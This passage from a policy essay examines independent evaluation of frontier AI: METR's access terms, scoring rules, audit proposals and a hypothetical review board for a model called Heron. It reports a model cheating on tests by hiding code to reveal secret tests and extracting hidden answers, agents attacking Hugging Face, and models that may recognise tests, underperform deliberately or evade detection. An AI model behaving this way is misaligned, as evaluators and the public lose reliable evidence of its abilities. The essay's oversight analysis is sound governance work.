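METR, a nonprofit that studies how well AI models complete long tasks on their own, publishes its terms, which makes them the easiest of any outside tester's to examine. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it accepts no payment for its evaluations, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and tokens, the units by which developers measure model use. This avoids the worst feature of the Gujarat audits, in which the plant paid the auditor. But METR still needs a developer's cooperation to test a model before release, so a developer that disliked its conclusions could refuse it early access to the next model.

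The developer's control over METR's text has varied:

| Evaluation | What the developer could do to the text | What METR could do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Its communications and legal team had to approve METR's post | Publish freely whatever depended only on public information |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Review and edit METR's draft summary | Sign off on the final version |
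| AI research at Anthropic, October 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them |

METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on the informal understanding that OpenAI's review would check only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions because of that review. It still warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, so the public should not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR had evaluated an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, under the same kind of agreement.

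The October terms are better for readers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. Readers can't check the reasoning, but they at least know that something is missing, which they wouldn't know if the developer could edit the text and nobody had to disclose the edits.

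Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were uncertain how to put it together. When evidence is this ambiguous, an assessor's independence matters most, and outsiders would most like to see the evidence for themselves.

An evaluation may also cover less than readers assume. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 through an API (a connection for software) for 10 business days, far less time than a NASA review board gets, and ran five tasks. METR asked whether AI had dramatically accelerated research at Anthropic, or now would. It did not try to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies or judge whether the model was aligned, meaning roughly that it reliably does what its developers intend. Anthropic wrote that external testing was "consistent with" its own finding on AI research. That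 wording is fair, but METR's work doesn't confirm the CB-1 grade or Anthropic's low estimate of the risk from misalignment. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names another outside evaluator, Frontier Design.

METR sometimes disagrees in public. In May 2026 it reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR has since updated its review, but the original still shows that a reviewer dependent on a company for access can publish serious criticism of it.

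Exchanging drafts reduces friction between the developer and the reviewer, but it makes it harder to tell what the reviewer changed. For a 2025 review of another Anthropic risk report, METR saw redacted and unredacted drafts and asked for more evidence, and both the report and the review went through several revisions. Anthropic may have corrected real errors before publication, as a program manager might after seeing an assessor's preliminary report, but readers can't judge that without a record of the changes.

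Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test frontier models. The UK institute has tested Claude Opus 5 on a cyber range, a simulated network for practicing attacks. Both bodies are publicly funded, so they don't need developers' money, but they rely on developers to provide models before release.

ARC Prize and Epoch AI are nonprofits that run benchmarks, mostly on models that anyone can buy access to. They therefore depend less on developers' goodwill, but learn less about how companies use their models internally. Both also have financial links to the industry. AI companies donate to ARC Prize, and OpenAI funded Epoch's FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI has access to most of the problems, and Epoch withholds the rest.

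| Tester | Who grants access | Who pays | Main use of the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | The developer, by agreement | Donors, with free access and tokens from developers | Its own reports and developers' system cards |
| UK AI Security Institute | The developer, voluntarily | The British government | Advice to government and developers |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The developer, voluntarily | The US government | Advice to government and developers |
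| ARC Prize | Nobody for public models, the developer for unreleased ones | Donors, including AI companies | A public leaderboard |
| Epoch AI | Mostly nobody, since it tests public models | Donors and clients, including OpenAI for FrontierMath | Public benchmark data |

A developer may delay a release because of what one of these groups finds, but the delay would be voluntary. By contrast, even the weakened Milestone B law requires an official to consider whether a technology has been demonstrated.

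### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

An independent tester still has to choose a scoring rule, and that choice can affect the result more than the model's performance does. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated.

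METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests, and in another task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same software.

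| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Suppose, for example, that a model makes ten attempts at a task that takes a person 20 hours. It solves the task without cheating four times, fails twice and cheats four times. If the tester counts cheating as failure, the success rate is 40%, which suggests a horizon below 20 hours. If the tester discards the cheating attempts, the rate is four out of six, or 67%. If the tester counts cheating as success, it is 80%. Both of these higher rates suggest a horizon above 20 hours.

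Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated assumes that it would have done about as well on them as on the others. But a model may cheat mainly when it can't solve the task, in which case discarding those attempts removes many of its failures. Discarding them also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks it most needed, which is why the upper end of the interval exceeds five years of full-time work.

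METR's usual rule is best for estimating how much work a model can do without cheating. It is less suitable for grading how dangerous a model is, because a model that breaks into the test to steal the answer has shown a skill that a security assessor would want to know about. The rule also affects rankings. At 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

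METR considered none of its three figures a robust measurement. It relied partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. That was reasonable, but it made the outside assessment depend on the developer's own evidence where independent measurement had failed. This problem will probably persist, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

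METR also found some reassurance in the cheating, because if OpenAI could catch the model cheating and concealing its misbehavior, it would probably catch worse tendencies too. A later model that misbehaved much less might really be better behaved, or it might have learned to avoid detection. METR considers it impossible to tell which from an ordinary pre-release test, because telling them apart would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

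### Two scores for Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model must learn to play without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. The harness is the software that passes each game to the model and controls what it can remember.

With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI-designed features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. The run with the adapter scored higher and cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Even with reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, well above its best result with the Standard harness.

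OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the model could keep its reasoning and condense its history. ARC Prize reported results from both harnesses in September. Whether or not the complaint prompted this, publishing two clearly labeled scores was a good decision, because the Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models on equal terms and the adapter is better for estimating what a customer can get from Astra.

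OpenAI's customers can also use the adapter's features, which makes it different from the laboratory cooler in the radar tests. The adapter's result is more relevant to a grade of dangerous ability, because a criminal would use whichever setup worked best. However, a puzzle score is not a grade of dangerous ability, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has reached artificial general intelligence.

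Labels help only if people repeat them along with the scores. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same mistake in its launch coverage. With the Standard harness for both models, Astra's score was about eight times Sol's, rather than thirteen times.

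ARC Prize has stronger rules against outside influence than one might expect from its funding. It discloses its donors, and none of them can edit or delay a result. Staff and board members with an interest in an AI company must stay out of decisions about testing that company's models. If ARC Prize tests a model before its public release, it must publish the results within 30 days of that release. Three academics review the testing policy, but not each result.

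ARC Prize's policy also caps spending at $10,000 per run, but the Astra results list costs from about $17,000 to $50,000, and ARC Prize doesn't explain the difference. This probably didn't bias the score, but it shows why published rules are useful. An outsider could notice the discrepancy only because ARC Prize published both the rule and the costs.

### Audits, embedded evaluators and the White House accord

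The European Union has gone furthest toward expecting outside evaluation. Its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers that sign it to have qualified independent evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks. A developer may skip the outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if the developer has looked for a qualified evaluator and found none. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a way to show that it complies with the EU's binding AI Act.

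The exception for similar models makes sense for minor updates, but it could allow the gradual drift described earlier if companies apply it broadly. Developers also choose the evaluators, so they can favor lenient ones, as program managers can when they select experts.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. A yearly audit is suited to checking whether a company follows its own procedures, but it is slow for grading models. OpenAI's first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity came about seven months after its first at High, so a company's models could advance a whole level between audits. A readiness grade can also go out of date within months.

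In California, one bill, SB 813, proposes new assessment bodies, and another, AB 1405, would have AI auditors enroll with a state agency, which would also take reports of misconduct. Enrollment would make it easier to trace a bad auditor, but a company could still choose the enrolled auditor it expected to be most lenient.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer. The news agency ANI reported in September that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to match this. Despite the name, this arrangement is closer to IEEE's "integrated" form of checking than to its "embedded" form, which uses the developer's own staff. Such evaluators understand the work better and can raise problems sooner, but may gradually adopt the developers' assumptions.

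Embedded evaluators could solve the problem that METR described with GPT-5.6 Sol, because they could see internal systems that a tester with ten days of API access can't. But the public might not learn much of what they find. METR had unusually high access for its October assessment at Anthropic, and most of the best evidence from it is still secret.

In the White House accord of September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to reports by the Associated Press and NDTV Profit. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. An external auditor could still find that a company had ignored its own rules, which would be embarrassing and perhaps costly. But if the auditor checks only compliance, a company with a badly placed threshold could pass every year. The Navy's short list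 of critical technologies for the Columbia submarine similarly complied with the Pentagon's guidance.

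## How a readiness-style review could grade frontier AI

In a readiness-style review, a panel outside the company would grade a written claim about a model, using evidence the panel had agreed on in advance. Published proposals describe many parts of this process, but none of the main ones applies the Pentagon's or NASA's review boards to models that companies build and sell as their own products, so the design below is a new, untried combination.

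### Published levels for AI

*Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) borrows most directly from NASA. Its scale runs from level 0, a mathematical idea, to level 9, a system in use. From level 4, developers must test on real data. At level 8, called "flight-ready", a panel representing all stakeholders goes through each requirement. Any change to a system in use sends it back to level 7 or lower.

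This scale suits a company that wants to know whether its tumor-detection software is ready for hospitals, but it doesn't suit grading danger, since a dependable hacking tool could pass many of the same technical tests. Most of the reviewers also come from inside the organization, and at level 0 the only reviewer is the head of the research team. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) similarly adapts the TRL scale to autonomous systems.

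In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of AI companies. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length and access | Estimated cost | What auditors could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, mainly through an API | $300,000 to $600,000 | Abilities that take skill to draw out, and any deliberate concealment |
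| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with internal documents, staff interviews and a partial view of the model's workings | $1 million or more | Problems in systems they did not sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception, or tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with hardware checks and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

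They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They don't consider the two highest levels feasible yet.

An AAL describes how thoroughly the auditors looked, whereas a TRL describes what they found. A report on an AI model should include both, because "no evidence of danger" means much less after a three-week review than after a year-long one. The Pentagon could also benefit from such a label, since a TRL of 6 for the patrol radar doesn't show whether the experts visited the test chamber or only read the company's slides.

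Brundage and colleagues drew lessons from six fields, including aviation and financial auditing, but not from weapons or NASA acquisition. The proposal closest to defense practice is *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025), a memorandum based on the work of Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models. The memorandum recommends that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies evaluate models through their existing test programs. But it deals with AI for government use, where an agency can refuse to adopt a model that fails.

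### The claim to be graded

If nobody tests the radar module at 70 °C, it stays at TRL 5, so missing evidence counts against the developer. But with an ordinary danger grade, a model that nobody has put through a difficult hacking test keeps a low grade, and the company can release it.

The board should therefore grade how well the company has demonstrated a safety claim. Suppose a company claims that an attacker who spends up to $1,000 on computing per attempt can use its model, Heron, to take over a typical company's network no more than one time in ten, even when Heron's safeguards are removed. The board could grade the evidence for this claim on a four-level scale.

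| Level | Support for the claim |
|---|---|
| 1 | An argument, with no tests of this model |
| 2 | Tests of separate steps, such as finding a flaw or stealing a password |
| 3 | Tests of whole attacks under simplified conditions |
| 4 | Tests of whole attacks with the tools, time and money a real attacker would have |

Level 4 corresponds to TRL 6. If the tests show the claim is false, the board reports that and assigns no level.

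This also removes most of the conflict between wanting a high grade for ability and a low one for danger. On this scale the company always wants a high level, as a program manager does, so the board knows which kind of exaggeration to look for. The board can also compare the safety claim with the company's advertising. A company that tells customers Heron can work alone on software for a week will have trouble arguing that Heron can't sustain a long attack.

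A TRL applies to one technology in one planned use, while a general-purpose model has thousands of uses. The board can't grade all of them, but it can grade a separate claim for each serious danger, plus one for the safeguards. It should then base its decision on the lowest level, because strong evidence about hacking doesn't compensate for weak evidence about biological weapons. Lavin and colleagues use the same rule for multi-part systems.

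The list of claims is as easy to manipulate as a list of critical technologies. The company should propose the list, since it knows the model best, but the board should have the final say and record which claims it left out.

### The relevant environment

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to learn much from a test about how a model behaves outside the test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, added that results vary more as testers move from a single model to a system and then to several agents working together.

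The board can't remove this problem, but it can make the company state the test conditions in advance. For Heron, these would include the attacker's budget and software tools, the number of attempts, and whether anyone is defending the network. The conditions should match an attacker's situation rather than a normal customer's. Like the radar test with a laboratory cooler, a test with $50 of computing per attempt may give a correct result, but under easier conditions than those in the claim.

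Brundage and colleagues describe two further ways a review can test the wrong thing. The released version may differ from the tested one, for example because the company has given it a new tool or relaxed a filter. Safeguards that each work on their own may also fail if an attacker splits a forbidden job into harmless-looking pieces and sends them through different chats. The board should therefore check that the tested version matches the released one and attack the safeguards as a whole. The company should also agree not to keep the board's test questions or train on them, because the next model could otherwise learn the answers.

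### Who appoints and pays the board

AI companies currently choose their embedded evaluators. Anthropic named Accenture as its first and will pay for the work, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. Accenture's specialists may do excellent work, but a harsh report could damage a partnership worth far more than the evaluation. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

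Companies can accept an outside panel when they have opposing interests in the grade, as a former deal between OpenAI and Microsoft illustrates. Microsoft had exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI therefore had a reason to want a high grade, and Microsoft a low one. In October 2025, according to OpenAI, they agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI.

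The April 2026 version of the deal made OpenAI's remaining payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (Microsoft, 2026). Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, takes this to mean that the AGI clause is dead.

The two companies had opposite interests, so neither could easily accept a panel that the other controlled. The people who want a strict danger grade are mostly members of the public, who don't sign the contract, so someone has to appoint the board on their behalf. The AGI panel, as announced, was also to start work only after OpenAI declared success. That order would be wrong for a danger review, because a company could avoid the review by saying nothing.

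A government science agency or an independent nonprofit could appoint seven members to each company's review board for staggered three-year terms. The company could object to a member's conflict of interest but not choose a replacement. Koivula and Tlaie point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025) that many qualified people have worked for AI companies and hold shares they can't yet sell. Brundage and colleagues would let such people do narrow technical work under a lead auditor who holds no direct stake, which is similar to questioning the retired radar specialist without giving him a vote.

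A levy on all the leading companies could pay for the boards. If six companies each released three major models a year and each review cost $1 million, the levy would total $18 million a year, or $3 million per company. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that insurers could pay, since they cover the cost of accidents and so have a reason to want accurate grades. That incentive is weaker for catastrophes, because an insurer can't lose more than it owns. A levy is simpler, as long as the companies can't reduce it after a bad report.

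### Access, replies and dissent

The board should have at least the access that Brundage and colleagues describe for AAL-2, including versions of the model without safeguards, samples of the training and testing logs, and interviews with staff. It also needs the right to ask for more. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, but they spent six days there over three visits, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data that a less experienced team might have missed.

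Companies legitimately fear that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. One precaution under discussion would bar an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This fits a design with a separate board for each company, but it makes companies harder to compare. A small common staff could address this by setting the test methods and seeing every board's grades, without seeing how any company trains its models.

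The company should be able to correct factual errors and ask the board to remove secrets. It should then write a reply, which the board prints with the report, but it shouldn't be able to approve the findings. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control their own conclusions, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it doesn't seek approval rights over the full text, only the removal of confidential information.

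A company can influence a report even without a veto. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report after feedback from OpenAI. They said nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and stood by their findings. But they also said their decisions had been affected by the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. A board whose access didn't depend on an invitation would have less reason to worry about that risk.

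The board should file its first draft with the body that appointed it before the company sees it. If a later version is much milder, someone outside the company can ask why.

Each member should also write down a level before the group discusses the evidence. The report should print all seven members' levels, so that a majority can't hide the doubts of the only specialist in network attacks.

### Who must act on the level

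A grade has little effect if the company can ignore it. The three main options for addressing this differ as much as the old and new versions of the Milestone B test.

- The company must consider the level. This needs no new law, but the company can release Heron at level 1.
- The company must reach level 4 or publish a waiver, signed by its chief executive, that explains why it is going ahead. Companies could promise this voluntarily, and a law could require it.
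- A regulator must approve the release. *Certified Safe* (2024) describes a system in which a developer has to show before release that a model and its safeguards meet each item on a list. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes reaching this point gradually. Companies would first share their own test results, independent bodies would later run the tests, and regulators could eventually refuse a release or demand more safeguards.

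The waiver is the best place to start. It leaves the decision with the company, so a mistaken review board can't block a useful model, but it makes a senior person publicly accept responsibility. However, the company may profit from a release while other people bear most of the harm. Legislators should therefore require a regulator's approval for the few claims that could lead to many deaths if they proved false.

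### Heron before two panels

Suppose Heron's developer ran 40 attacks on simulated company networks, with safeguards off and $50 of computing per attempt, and three (7.5%) succeeded.

In one version of the story, the company picks and pays three respected security specialists. It gives them three weeks, API access and a summary of its tests. They repeat some of the attacks and get similar results. The networks are realistic, the success rate is below one in ten, and the panel assigns level 4. Nobody has lied, but the company chose the $50 budget, and the panel had neither the time nor the authority to change it.

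In the other version, a standing board has followed the company since Heron's predecessor. It remembers that the earlier model succeeded about three times as often when the budget rose from $50 to $1,000. The claim covers attackers who spend up to $1,000, so the board assigns level 3 to the same evidence and asks for 40 more attempts at the full budget. These cost $40,000 and take a week, and nine (22.5%) succeed. If the true rate were 10%, the chance of nine or more successes would be less than 2%, so the board reports that the claim is false.

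| | Developer-picked panel | Standing board |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the test budget | The company | The board, within the terms of the claim |
| Knowledge of earlier models | What the company provides | Its own records |
| Result on the original evidence | Level 4 | Level 3 |
| Result after more tests | No more tests | Claim is false |

The company can now strengthen its safeguards and rely on a claim about them, make a more modest claim about Heron, or publish a waiver.

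The specialists could have been more careful even with the original results. A model with a true success rate of 10% would have about a 42% chance of producing three or fewer successes in 40 attempts, so the tests barely distinguish a safe model from one at the limit. A good panel would have noticed this regardless of who chose it.

The grades therefore differ mainly because the standing board knew the earlier results and could order a test, not because its members were more honest. The specialists would probably have found the problem too if the company had given them those results and another month, and a standing board with only three weeks of API access could easily have missed it. The two panels would also have agreed if the evidence had been clear, for example if Heron had failed all 400 attempts at the full budget.

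The standing board could itself be wrong. It may be reluctant to admit that it graded the predecessor too generously, or it may be too strict because it fears blame for a disaster more than blame for a delay. The written claim gives the company some protection against this. The board can insist on $1,000 per attempt, but it can't fail Heron because an attacker with $1 million might succeed.

### The argument from analogy

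The argument for copying defense and space reviews runs roughly as follows:

1. AI companies, like weapons programs, gain from a favorable grade, and the evidence leaves room for judgment.
2. Outsiders can learn enough to judge that evidence.
3. A model's behavior in tests is a fair guide to its behavior in use.
4. The grade arrives in time and stays valid long enough to matter.
5. Someone with power over the project acts on it.
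6. Independent grades improve decisions about weapons and spacecraft, so they would probably improve decisions about AI.

The premise about incentives is the strongest, especially if the board grades safety claims. Outsiders can probably learn enough if they have good access, though the best specialists may work for the companies. The other premises face more serious objections.

#### No buyer has to agree

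The Pentagon and NASA pay for their systems, so they can stop a program by withholding money. An AI company can build a model with its investors' money and release it without a buyer's approval.

The best reply is that a law can require the review in place of a buyer. Aircraft makers also develop products with private money, but they can't sell an airliner for passenger service until a regulator has certified it. Until there is such a law, large customers can apply some pressure. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI, particularly for health and defense. This would help, but a company that earns 5% of its revenue from governments may give up those contracts rather than delay a model.

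A release rule also comes too late for some dangers. A company may use a model internally for months before selling it, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own tests. The board should review a model before the company gives it wide internal access, as well as before release. The earlier review matches Milestone B more closely, because that milestone comes before full development rather than before sale.

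#### A year-long review outlasts the model

A Pentagon risk assessment team starts planning 12 to 14 months before a milestone, and an AI company may replace its model in that time. Karnofsky (2024) argues in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that AI companies should adopt imperfect safety practices early and keep revising them, because mature ones could take decades to develop. On this view, a formal board might entrench today's poor tests.

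A board that reviews each of a company's models in turn, rather than a single model, avoids much of the delay. Suppose the first review takes 12 months, nine of which go to agreeing on access, writing the claims and building the simulated networks. The board can reuse most of that work for the next model, so the second review takes about three months. If the board tests early versions during training, perhaps only four weeks of work will remain at the end. The board can also improve its tests after each model, which fits Karnofsky's advice.

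The grade should lapse when the model changes significantly. Brundage and colleagues propose certificates that list the conditions they depend on and become invalid when those conditions change. The board would have to decide which changes require a new review, because fully reviewing every small update would be impractical. It should also compare each new model with a fixed baseline, not just the previous model, to catch gradual drift.

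#### The model may recognize the test

An AI model may recognize a test and act differently, and may even do badly on purpose, while a radar module behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. This is the hardest objection, because it undermines the evidence that the rest of the review depends on.

Suppose that in 12 of Heron's 40 low-budget attempts, its written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test, and none of those 12 succeeded. All three successes were then among the other 28 attempts, a rate of 11%, which is above the limit in the claim. Heron may have been holding back in the 12 attempts. Or the networks in those attempts may have been harder and more artificial, so that Heron failed despite trying and also suspected a test.

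The board can investigate by making the networks more realistic, training a copy of Heron to try harder at similar tasks, and looking for signs of deliberate failure in the model's internal workings. None of these methods is certain to work, but the board doesn't have to prove that Heron cheated, because it is grading how well the company has demonstrated its claim. If the board can't rule out cheating, the claim stays at level 3. If models become so good at recognizing tests that no board can honestly assign level 4, every release will need a waiver, but the public will know why.

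#### The original may not work

The analogy's weakest premise may be that independent grades improve decisions about weapons and spacecraft, since there is so little direct evidence that they do. The analogy can suggest a sensible way to organize a review of frontier AI, but it can't show that grades would improve decisions about AI when the Pentagon and NASA haven't demonstrated that benefit themselves.

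AI companies could produce better evidence of whether assessors are right, and produce it more quickly. It takes a decade to learn whether a radar's assessors were right, and the radar is built only once. Two panels can test identical copies of Heron in the same month without seeing each other's work. If the appointing body did this for a random sample of models, with the company choosing one panel and the body choosing the other, it could learn within a year or two how often the panels' grades differ. Extra tests at the full budget would then help show which panel was more accurate.
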